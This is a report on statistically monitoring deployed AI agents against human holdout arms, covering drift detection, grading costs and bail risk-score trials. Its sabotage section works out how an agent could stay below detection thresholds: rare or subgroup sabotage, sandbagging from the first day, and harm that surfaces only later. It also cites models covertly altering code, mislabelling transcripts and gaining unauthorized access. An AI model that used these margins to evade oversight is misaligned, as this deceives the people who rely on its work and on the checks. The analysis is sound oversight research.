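The control limit determines the balance between false alarms and delay. The manual for SAS's statistics software describes one way to choose it, using the average run length, which is the expected number of samples before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. By a standard approximation, the chart above would give a false alarm about once in ten years and detect a 3-point rise after two or three weeks on average, but a 1-point rise would take about 29 weeks to detect. If the office changed k to 0.5 and h to 8, the false alarm rate would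 stay about the same. The average delay would fall to 15 weeks for a 1-point rise but grow to nearly four weeks for a 3-point rise. Because neither setting is faster for both, some organisations run two charts.

These delays assume that the office knows the baseline gap exactly. If the true baseline is −1.5 points and the office has estimated −2, the 0.5-point error uses up the entire allowance of the chart tuned to 1-point changes, and the chart will eventually raise a false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) criticizes classic methods more broadly because they often set the limit by assuming a known or simple distribution before the change. That assumption is hard to justify for the free text that language models read and write.

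### What anytime-valid tests add

Even a well-designed CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas an anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising one, no matter how often the office checks the results or when it stops.

Many of these tests work like a series of bets. The office pairs each human-decided file with a random agent file from the same week. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and stakes a tenth of the current fortune on each pair. The fortune grows by 10% if only the agent's decision is wrong, shrinks by 10% if only the caseworker's is wrong, and otherwise stays the same. As long as the agent is no worse than the caseworkers, the game does not favour the gambler, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. The office can therefore check after every pair and raise the alarm at £20, with at most a 5% chance of a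 false alarm over the whole life of the system.

A drawback is that the gambler may be nearly broke by the time the agent gets worse. If the agent starts out 2 points better than the caseworkers, the gambler keeps losing money for as long as that lasts, and then has to win it back. Newer methods called e-detectors keep starting fresh bets, much as a CUSUM returns to zero. They replace the lifetime guarantee with a guarantee that false alarms will be far apart on average.

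Li compared a betting test with a calibrated CUSUM-type chart on a real but subtle change, in which a newer version of the grading model gave slightly more generous scores. Both methods kept false alarms below 10%. The betting test detected the change in 97% of runs with one dataset and 83% with the other, while the chart detected it in 8% and 40%. Li designed the betting test, and the comparison covers only one kind of stream, so a CUSUM might do better elsewhere. The chart also needed 60 drift-free streams to set its limit, which an organisation with a new AI system does not have.

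### Does randomized data speed up detection?

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed comparison of monitoring designs, using a simulation in which AI advises and people decide. The simulated algorithm predicts whether a hospital patient will need an unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. This is another case of performative prediction, because patients with high predicted risks tend to get more follow-up.

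The simulation compared three criteria for raising an alarm:

- **Average accuracy.** Among patients whom the algorithm expects to return, enough do return, and among those it expects to stay well, enough do stay well.
- **Accuracy by subgroup.** The same holds within each group of patients that the hospital has named in advance.
- **No overconfidence.** The predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient. If the algorithm gives a 90% risk, for example, the true risk should not be far below 90%.

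Each criterion had its own version of a CUSUM, which ran on both observational and randomized data. In the observational data, clinicians chose the treatment and followed the algorithm closely. In the randomized data, treatment was assigned at random, with odds that favoured the recommended treatment less strongly than clinicians did. The control limits allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 steps, with one new patient per step.

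Feng and colleagues tested twelve versions of a sudden change, at step 500, in the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. Each version changed outcomes under one of the two treatments and shifted patients' risks by either 10 or 20 percentage points. The change affected all patients, a known subgroup with 40% of them, or a subgroup with 35% that did not match any the monitor tracked.

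Randomized data sped up detection only when the shift affected the less common treatment, and slowed it when the shift affected the more common one. When clinicians followed the algorithm closely, the observational data already had plenty of cases of the more common treatment, and randomization moved some of those patients to the other treatment.

The choice of criterion mattered more consistently. The test for overconfidence was the most powerful throughout, especially when the shift was small or affected few patients, even though the simulation gave the other two criteria more lenient limits than usual. The overconfidence test also worked about as well without randomization, so Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to use this criterion with observational data for the readmission algorithm. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because an alarm may mean that the algorithm has got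 worse or that its predictions for some small group were wrong from the start.

A naive chart, which ignored the algorithm's effect on treatment, was the fastest to detect the shift when it affected everybody, because the chart's measure of accuracy had already dropped when the hospital introduced the algorithm. In other versions, the chart was among the slowest.

Feng and colleagues randomized the treatment, whereas a holdout randomizes whether a human or the AI decides, so an organisation can't use their simulation to estimate how long its own holdout would take to detect a change. But the reason for the mixed result also applies to a holdout. Randomization removes bias but doesn't add data, so a monitor is still slow when it has few cases, and a holdout's human arm is small by design.

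### Waiting for the outcomes

All the delays so far start when outcomes become known, which can be long after the decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period. A bank may not learn that a card payment was fraudulent until the customer complains days or weeks later, and a hospital may wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was right.

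The blind period adds to the detection delay. If the benefits office needs four weeks of files to detect a 3-point rise and its assessors grade each file three months after the decision, the alarm comes about 17 weeks after the agent gets worse. By then the agent has made about 9,600 additional wrong decisions. Doubling the human arm would save only two weeks, so the office would gain more by grading sooner, even if its assessors then had less complete tax records.

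Applications may also wait longer in one arm than in the other. If the agent decides within a minute and a caseworker takes three weeks, their March decisions concern applications from different periods. The office should compare applications by arrival date, and only after enough time has passed to observe the outcomes in both arms.

Solozobov tested whether signals that are available immediately could detect drift during the blind period. The test used about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift added and the outcomes hidden for 30 to 180 days. A combination of these signals detected every change in the make-up of the transactions, but missed concept drift that left the transactions looking the same.

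For language models, a plausible signal of drift can even move in the wrong direction. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed sessions in which models switched from answering fresh prompts to answering after a long conversation. Their accuracy fell, but two automatic measures of text quality rose because the failing models' replies were more alike and still coherent. A monitor that checked only for drops in text quality would have missed the failure.

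### When only some cases go wrong

An agent may get worse at one kind of case and stay the same on the rest. Suppose self-employed people make up 10% of applicants, and the agent's error rate for them rises from 10% to 20%. The overall gap rises by only 1 point, which takes about 7,100 human-decided files to detect. If the office looks at self-employed applicants separately, it needs about 71 of their files in the human arm, or about 710 human-decided files in all. In general, if a subgroup makes up a share s of the tasks, looking at it separately reduces the number of human-decided tasks needed by a factor of 1/s.

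The office does not know in advance which group will be affected, so it has to watch many. If it watches 20 groups and divides the 5% chance of a false alarm equally among them, the requirement for self-employed applicants rises to about 1,340 human-decided files in all, which is still less than a fifth of what the overall test needs.

Li found a similar difference in graded samples of AI output. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, whether the more expensive grading model checked 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. A monitor that followed each topic separately could detect the decline with the same amounts of grading.

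Monitoring subgroups helps only if someone has thought of the right ones. For example, the agent might fail on self-employed applicants with two addresses, and the office might not have a separate chart for that group or any similar one. Dolin and colleagues list finding the affected subgroups among the open problems of monitoring in medicine. Very rare errors are even harder to detect, particularly if an AI system makes them deliberately.

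### Updates restart the clock

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) write in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* that hospitals usually respond to an alarm by finding the cause, correcting the model and restarting monitoring. Their own method begins with a stretch of data that they assume is free of drift. The benefits office would likewise need a new baseline gap after each update to its agent.

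Frequent updates limit how much the office can learn about each version. If the benefits office updated its agent every nine weeks, roughly as often as micro1 logged updates to its interview agent, it would have about 3,500 human-decided files per version. That is enough to detect a 2-point change in the gap from one version to the next, but not a 1-point change. An agent that lost half a point with every update could therefore become 3 points worse in a year without any single comparison triggering an alarm. To catch such a decline, the office should also keep a long-term chart that uses the gap at adoption as its baseline and is not reset.

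If an update makes the agent worse, a new baseline can also hide the damage, because the chart would start from the worse performance. For planned updates, the office can avoid this by letting the old version handle a random half of the AI arm for a while. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 14,100 graded decisions from each half, which the agent produces in a week and a half. This doesn't work if the supplier has withdrawn the old version or changed the model without telling anyone.

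When an AI model does the grading, an update to that model can set off an alarm too. Li addresses this by keeping a fixed set of human-graded items and having the current grading model rescore them at regular intervals. Because the items never change, a shift in their scores must come from the grader. With 200 such items and a check after every fifth new item, the method detected the subtle version change in all 60 runs with one dataset and 50 of 60 with the other, typically after about 500 items. With 50 items and a check after every twentieth, it succeeded in only 7% of runs.

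### Getting more from each graded file

Since expert grading is expensive, much recent research tries to get the same precision from fewer expert grades. The most common approach is prediction-powered inference, which combines cheap grades for many files with expert grades for a few. Suppose an AI grader checks all of the agent's 18,850 decisions in a week and marks 7% as wrong. Assessors check a random 400 of them and find 9% wrong, while the AI grader marked 7% of the same 400 as wrong. The office adds the 2-point difference to the AI grader's overall figure and gets an estimate of 9%. This correction removes the AI grader's bias on average, however bad the grader is. A better AI grader makes the estimate more precise, and if its marks correlate at 0.7 with the assessors', the office needs only about half as many expert grades.

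Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built an anytime-valid alarm on this idea. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions, which were too hard for it from step 200 onwards. At each step the monitor received one question with a known answer and 15 without. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. An alarm that used only the known answers went off at about step 530. Adding an AI model's guesses at the other answers made it go off at about step 500, or about step 450 with the strongest of the AI models.

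Zhang and colleagues' method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect drift in a system that has run well for years. After 100 good weeks, a 3-point rise in the error rate would take 50 weeks to raise that average by 1 point. A CUSUM avoids this problem because it returns to zero during good periods, so earlier good weeks don't offset a later rise.

Other methods choose which files the experts should see. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends experts more of the cases where the predictions are uncertain, then reweights the results to avoid bias. In simulated data and three healthcare tasks, its confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those of a similar method with a single predictor, though only at some budgets. Because interval width shrinks with the square root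 of the sample size, this is equivalent to having 1.2 to 2.8 times as many expert grades.

Operators can also collect more grades when something looks wrong. Ginart and colleagues have experts check cases more often when the inputs are unusual, but always keep some checks going in case a decline doesn't show in the inputs. On eight data streams, this balanced accuracy and cost better than checking on a fixed schedule. Li raised the grading rate as evidence of a decline built up. This saved money but took longer to detect a decline, and for faint declines it was no better than spending the same budget evenly.

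These methods can greatly reduce the number of expert grades needed to measure the agent's error rate. But the number of files that caseworkers decide still limits how quickly the comparison can detect drift, even if assessors grade every one. The office could train a model to forecast from an application how likely a caseworker is to get it wrong, and use the forecasts to correct for chance differences between the arms. However, human errors are hard to forecast, and a correlation of 0.3 between the forecasts and the actual errors would reduce the number of human-decided files needed by only 9%.

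## Can it detect subtle sabotage?

So far, this report has treated errors as accidental. If an AI system makes some of them deliberately, a holdout has one clear advantage over the system's own records, because the system takes no part in the human arm's decisions. The benefits office's agent never handles the applications that go to caseworkers, so it cannot adapt its behaviour to them, and the caseworkers' error rate does not depend on the agent's account of its own work. If the agent attributes a rise in mistakes to more complicated applications in its case notes, the office can check whether the caseworkers' error rate rose too.

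This advantage covers only one side of the comparison. Any sabotage happens in the AI arm, and if a sabotaged decision looks right to the assessors, the gap between the arms does not change. The office can help by choosing which files to grade only after the agent has finished them, so that no file is marked in advance for checking.

The calculations below favour the holdout because, unless stated otherwise, they assume that assessors recognise every wrong decision. They also assume that caseworkers are wrong in 10% of cases and that the agent is normally wrong in 6%.

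### Small failures across many tasks

Suppose the agent begins to spoil 1 decision in every 100, which adds about 9,800 wrong decisions a year. Each one looks like an ordinary misreading of a payslip, so the office can detect the sabotage only as a 1-percentage-point rise in the error rate. It needs about 10,900 new human-decided files for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. This estimate uses the same sample-size formula as for drift, with a year of earlier data as the baseline. Collecting the files takes 28 weeks, during which the agent makes more than 5,000 extra wrong decisions. It makes more while the files wait for grading.

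The office will probably miss any rise of less than about 0.6 points, no matter how long it waits, because its baseline is a sample of 20,000 human-decided files and new files don't reduce the chance error in that sample. An agent could add about 5,800 wrong decisions a year and stay below that threshold. Four years of baseline data would halve the threshold, but few agents stay unchanged for that long.

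As with drift, sabotage confined to one group is easier to find if the office tracks that group separately. Suppose the agent's error rate jumps from 6% to 26% in one district that sends 2% of the applications. The overall rate rises by only 0.4 points, which is below the detection floor. The district's rate rises by 20 points, and the office needs about 40 human-decided files from there to detect the change. Detection takes five or six weeks, even if the office watches 50 such districts and divides its allowance for false alarms among them.

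### Sabotage in one task in 10,000

At a rate of 1 decision in 10,000, the agent sabotages 98 applications a year and raises its error rate by 0.01 percentage points. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 70 million human-decided applications, which would take the office's human arm 3,500 years. Even if caseworkers decided every application, they would need 70 years.

Such rare sabotage matters most where some tasks carry much higher stakes than others. A single wrongly refused claim does limited damage, but an agent that maintains a payment system's code could do a great deal of damage with one bad change. If each of the 98 sabotaged tasks did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, together they would do more harm than the agent's 58,800 ordinary mistakes in a year. An error rate misses this because it counts every mistake equally. Weighting mistakes by harm would not help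 much, because the result would depend on whether a handful of rare events happened to fall into the graded sample.

A random audit of the agent's finished work is far more efficient here than comparing averages, and it needs no human arm. The chance that n randomly chosen files include at least one sabotaged decision is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 files. Recognising the sabotage is much harder than sampling it, because those files would contain, on average, three sabotaged decisions among about 1,800 ordinary errors. If reviewers recognised only one in five sabotaged decisions as sabotage, they would need to read about 150,000 files for a 95% chance of finding one.

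AI developers have the same difficulty with rare events. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that its evidence was strongly reassuring about harm that would require the model to act reliably for a long time without being detected, but less reassuring about harm from one-off actions.

### Sabotage from the first day

A monitor that looks for change can detect sabotage only if it has data from before the sabotage began. Suppose the agent could reach an error rate of 4% but delivers 6% from the day the office adopts it. The gap is −4 points in the first month and still −4 points two years later, so tracking it over time won't raise an alarm. The size of the gap also looks reassuring, because the agent's error rate is well below the caseworkers'. Yet applicants receive 19,600 wrong decisions a year that the agent could have avoided.

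The better the agent could be, the more it can underperform without falling behind people:

| Lowest error rate the agent could reach | Errors it could add and still match caseworkers | Avoidable wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 points | 19,600 |
| 4% | 6 points | 58,800 |
| 1% | 9 points | 88,200 |

As AI systems overtake people, a human reference becomes less useful, at least for judging whether a system is doing its best. It also becomes a noisy way to detect change. If a very good agent's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the office needs about 14,100 human-decided files in each period to detect the change in the gap between the agent's error rate and the caseworkers', because the caseworkers' errors add so much noise. Comparing the agent with its own past would take only about 2,300 graded files per period, but that comparison can't rule out harder cases as the cause.

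To detect sabotage from the first day, the office needs some idea of what the agent could achieve, and tests before deployment are one way to get this. If the agent got 4% of test files wrong and gets 6% of live ones wrong, the live files may be harder. But if caseworkers also decided the test files and were wrong on 10% of both sets, harder files are an unlikely reason for the agent's extra errors. Sabotage would then be one possible explanation, and a leak of the test answers into the agent's training data would be another. The comparison would miss sabotage if the agent had underperformed equally in the tests.

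METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests how well public models do work that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Deciding benefits claims is a narrower job, so the office might learn enough by giving some files to an agent from another supplier. If that agent reached 4%, the office would know that 4% was possible.

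### Harm outside the measured outcome

The office's assessors check whether the applicant was eligible and whether the amount was right. Suppose sabotage damages 3% of cases, but assessors can see only a third of the damage when they grade the files. The gap then rises by 1 point instead of 3, and the number of human-decided files needed in each period rises from about 1,570 to 14,100. In general, if a share v of the damage shows up in the measured outcome, the number needed is multiplied by 1/v², and if none of it shows up, no holdout is large enough.

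If the harm is delayed, v can be zero for a long time. An agent might decide a claim correctly but enter the wrong date for its next review, so the applicant keeps receiving money after becoming ineligible. Assessors who check eligibility and amount three months after the decision would mark the file as correct. If the agent did this to 1 file in 100 and the first overpayments came to light after a year, about 9,800 files would have wrong review dates by then.

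Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that leading AI models acting as agents covertly changed code in simulated high-stakes scenarios. The models also mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. A holdout that scored only the immediate task could miss a mislabelled transcript, because the damage would appear in whatever people later built from the labels. The benefits office would run this risk if it trained its next agent on the current agent's decisions.

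### What an alarm leaves open

A rise in the gap is not in itself evidence of sabotage. Suppose the office believes that sabotage causes 1 in 100 drops in quality of this size. If sabotage and ordinary decay are equally likely to set off the alarm, the probability of sabotage after the alarm is still 1 in 100. To change that figure, the office needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

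The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* defines a model's computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or inconsistent with Anthropic's written principles for the model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, points out that this definition leaves out honest mistakes. It also states that misaligned computation "need not be observable". Two wrongful refusals with identical wording could therefore differ in whether they came from misaligned computation, but an error rate would count them the same way.

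An alarm is thus a reason to start an investigation. In the benefits office, it might go like this:

1. The office checks the measurement. Assessors may have changed their standards, experienced caseworkers may have left, or somebody may have moved files between the arms.
2. It works out when the rise began and compares the date with its log of updates. If the old version of the agent is still available, engineers run both versions on the same files.
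3. People read the wrong decisions from both arms, looking for mistakes that only the agent makes. If the agent's error rate has risen from 6% to 9%, about a third of its wrong decisions are due to the change, and nobody knows in advance which ones.
4. Engineers rerun some files with a single irrelevant detail altered, such as the applicant's district. If the decision changes, they have found something the agent responds to and shouldn't.

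Even the fourth step does not prove intent, because a bias the model learned in training would produce the same result. The office should send the affected cases to caseworkers without waiting to establish intent, since a wrongly refused applicant is worse off either way. Intent matters for what the office does afterwards. A careless edit to the instructions calls for a correction and a review of the decisions made since. If the evidence points to sabotage, the office also has to doubt the agent's earlier work, including on tasks that never had a holdout.

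Such investigations can be very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one that followed a different type of failure, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. The scan had missed some transcripts, which in August turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

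That search could look for concrete signs, such as public web addresses, but a plausible misreading of a payslip has no such sign. The first review also began because of events at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, according to thezvi, not because of an alarm at Anthropic.

### How developers assess the risk

AI developers have their own reasons to worry about subtle sabotage, because their models now do much of their internal work. The August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The first is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model broadly underperforms on safety-relevant research. Others include sabotaging particular safety projects, hiding weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of future models. A holdout would be most likely to detect diffuse sandbagging, which lowers the average quality of the work. Most of the others could succeed through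 a few actions or do their damage much later.

Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs of it. Much of its later argument depends on this claim, because seeing no sabotage is reassuring only if sabotage would have been visible. Anthropic adds that, for most threats from internal use that could still be reversed, a model would probably have to try many times and monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. For example, if monitoring had a 5% chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 attempts. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the monitor missed them all for the same reason, it would be no more likely to catch one of 60 attempts than to catch a single attempt.

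In a separate claim in the report, Anthropic argues that diffuse sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that monitoring might catch it. thezvi agrees that the effects are probably too small to be a serious problem today, and that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered over time. He is much less sure that anyone would catch a model that did worse work because it lacked motivation, and he calls the argument overconfident.

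A holdout could in principle help with this case, because it measures the quality of the work and doesn't depend on finding signs of a plan. In practice, research is a bad fit. To detect a 5-point change in the gap at a 10% error rate, people would have to complete about 570 tasks without AI in each period. If each task took one researcher a week, that would be about 11 person-years per period, not counting grading. Research projects also differ from one another far more than benefits claims do.

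Anthropic instead relies heavily on automated monitors that scan records of what its agents do and pass the most worrying ones to researchers, who read about 50 a week. Fifty records flagged as suspicious should be worth far more than 50 random ones, so it would be unfair to judge Anthropic by the more than 11 years its researchers would need to read 30,000. The flagged records are worth less if the monitors don't recognise the kind of sabotage in question, and subtle underperformance is a likely example. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

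The August report rates the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". In an outside assessment that METR published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

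Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future, but here outside experts had to judge the risk from the developer's own account of its models. A human arm is meant to reduce that dependence. The judgment also may not last, because it rests on the models' limited capabilities, and a month later Kinniment and colleagues found capabilities improving quickly.

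In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That record is good evidence against sabotage that quickly causes conspicuous harm, but poor evidence against a 1-point rise in ordinary-looking errors, which a benefits office would need half a year to detect even with a holdout.

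METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. An organisation with a holdout could make one such claim by publishing the gap along with a threshold it had fixed in advance. But that claim would cover only the quality of the agent's work on one stream of tasks, and an agent could meet the threshold for years while holding back.

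## What have trials of risk scores in courts shown?

In American courts, researchers have run randomized trials that gave judges an algorithm's risk score in some cases and withheld it in others, then followed the defendants for up to two years. Judges made every decision, so the trials tested advice to people rather than AI that decides alone. The trials also covered a fixed period. No court appears to have let an AI system decide bail cases, or to have kept such a comparison running as a monitor. But the researchers faced problems that a holdout would also face, such as long waits for outcomes and court procedures that changed midway.

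### How the Dane County trial worked

The Public Safety Assessment is a points system for predicting how defendants will behave if released before trial. Researchers funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures built it from past court records. It uses nine factors based on a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new offence, plus a warning flag for violent offences. It is AI only in a broad sense. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that its weights appear to come from logistic regression, a classical statistical method, and to have been rounded to whole numbers.

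A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge mainly chooses between a signature bond, where the defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing, and cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money before being released. This choice does not fully determine who goes home, because some defendants pay the bail and some with a signature bond stay in jail when another authority, such as immigration, wants to hold them.

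In the trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation if the number was even, and the judge decided without them if it was odd. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming, so prosecutors could not time a charge to get or avoid a score. This worked much like a coin flip, but a standing holdout would be safer if a computer drew random numbers, because staff who work with an odd-even rule for years may learn to exploit it.

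Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up for each case. The researchers tracked missed court dates, new offences (counted as arrests or citations), new violent offences, days in jail before the case ended, and several measures of racial fairness.

### Judges changed some decisions, but not measurably for the better

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyzes interim data on first arrests. Judges had a risk score in 948 cases and no score in 943. The researchers knew the recommendation in both groups.

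| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, score recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, score recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges' decisions agreed with the score 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it (standard error 2.0), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But they set cash bail about equally often with and without the score. The score therefore changed which people had to pay, and a court that monitored only its overall bail rate would have missed the effect.

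The researchers found no significant improvement in accuracy. Applying the subtraction method for selective labels to the counts that Imai and colleagues give for a slightly earlier version of the data yields an estimate of the change in errors. Without the score, 22.4% of all defendants received a signature bond and then reoffended, compared with 21.3% with it, so judges made this error 1.1 points less often with the score. The share who received a signature bond and did not reoffend was 52.4% without the score and 53.1% with it, which implies that judges set unnecessary cash bail 0.7 points less often with the score. In total, the error rate was about 1.7 points lower with the score. The 95% margin of error is about 7.3 points either way, so a trial of this size can show little about whether the score improves accuracy.

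That margin is larger than any effect the score could plausibly have had. If the score only moved judges towards its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. If all of those changes had corrected mistakes, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points, and a trial with this margin would still have failed to detect the improvement about two times out of three. So the interim result is weak evidence that the score failed to help.

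Judges working alone disagreed with the score in 30% of cases, so letting the score decide would have changed about five times as many decisions as showing it to judges did. This gives a holdout that compares the score's decisions with judges' decisions an advantage over a trial that shows judges the score, because when more decisions differ between two arms, the difference in error rates can be larger and easier to detect.

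An average effect close to zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. Imai and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. Women made up only about a fifth of the sample.

### How would the score or a language model have done alone?

The score's recommendations never decided a case on their own, so comparing them with the judges' decisions gives only a range for the difference in error rates. The range was narrow enough to show that the score alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges without the score set it in 25%. The difference in the opposite error, releasing somebody who then reoffends, was not statistically significant.

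The analysis favours the judges over the score if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. At lower ratios, the data are inconclusive. The analysis did not favour the score at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

They also asked Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, to decide the same cases. It would also have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges. But the model received only the inputs to the risk score, whereas judges also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family. Llama 3 is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a current AI agent with the full file would perform.

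A court could try showing judges the score only in cases where it helps. The best rule the researchers found was to show it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. They estimated that this would lower the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results to the county. Judges again moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants with a score of 5 for new offences, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. Most of the difference was in cash bail of $500 or less.

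These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. With the score, 28% of cases involved a new offence, compared with 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the score poorly distinguishes risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court dates only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail rarely changes behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way.

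If the estimate is right that cash bail would deter 5% of defendants from reoffending, a monitor that compared only reoffending between two arms could hardly detect bad bail decisions. If an AI system took over and wrongly gave signature bonds to a fifth of the people whom cash bail would have deterred, the reoffending rate would rise by only 1 percentage point. With cases split equally, detecting that rise would take about 31,000 cases in each arm. The monitor would also miss unnecessary cash bail, which harms a defendant without changing the number of offences. A court therefore has to decide in advance whether to monitor outcomes or the quality of decisions, because decisions can get worse while outcomes hardly change.

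### Other reforms during the trial

Dane County was reforming other parts of its pretrial system before and during the trial. According to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, the county shortened the time between arrest and first hearing, tested defendants for drugs less often, sent more text-message reminders of court dates, and issued more citations in place of arrests.

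These reforms could have biased a before-and-after comparison in either direction. If reminders reduced missed court dates, the score might have looked more effective than it was. If police gave citations to the least risky people, the defendants who still came to a hearing would have been riskier on average, and the score might have looked less effective than it was. The trial avoided both errors because its two groups went through the same reforms.

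### What a trial of this size could detect

With about 945 cases in each group, the interim data gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points in an outcome that occurred in about 20% of cases. For new offences, which occurred in about 28% of cases, the difference had to be nearly 6 points to have the same chance of being detected. For violent offences, which occurred in about 6% of cases, it had to be 3 points, or half their usual rate.

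The 1,891 interim cases were around 40% of those enrolled, which implies that the full trial had roughly 4,700. A trial of that size can detect a difference of about 3.6 percentage points in the rate of new offences. If the score had raised the rate from 27% to 30%, the researchers would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing the increase, even after 30 months with half of all cases in the control group.

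A 2% holdout in the same county would be far less informative than the half-and-half trial. Based on the interim data, it would assign about 38 first arrests a year to judges working alone. Detecting a 5-percentage-point gap in an outcome near 20% requires about 500 such cases, which would take 13 years to collect. The trial needed about one year of arrests for the same precision. A small court would have to assign a much larger share of its cases to judges alone, pool its data with other courts, or accept that it could detect only very large failures.

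Many analyses of the trial used only first arrests, and *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) explains why later arrests are harder to use. A person can enter the trial again only after another arrest, which may depend on what the judge decided the first time. If one arm releases more people and some of them reoffend, that arm will produce more second arrests, and the people who return from it will differ from those who return from the other arm. Random assignment still makes new cases comparable, but an analyst must account for how earlier decisions affected who came back. The benefits office would have the same difficulty with refused applicants who apply again.

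The estimates also depend on how judges respond to the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explored this by using the Dane County data to simulate several judges.

### The same score had a different effect in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger trial of the same score in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. The judges made these decisions from paper files, without a hearing. The trial assigned defendants, rather than cases, to groups, so somebody arrested twice stayed in the same group.

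In this trial, giving judges the score clearly increased the share of defendants they released without cash bail, from 18% to 24%. The margin of error on that difference is less than 2 points.

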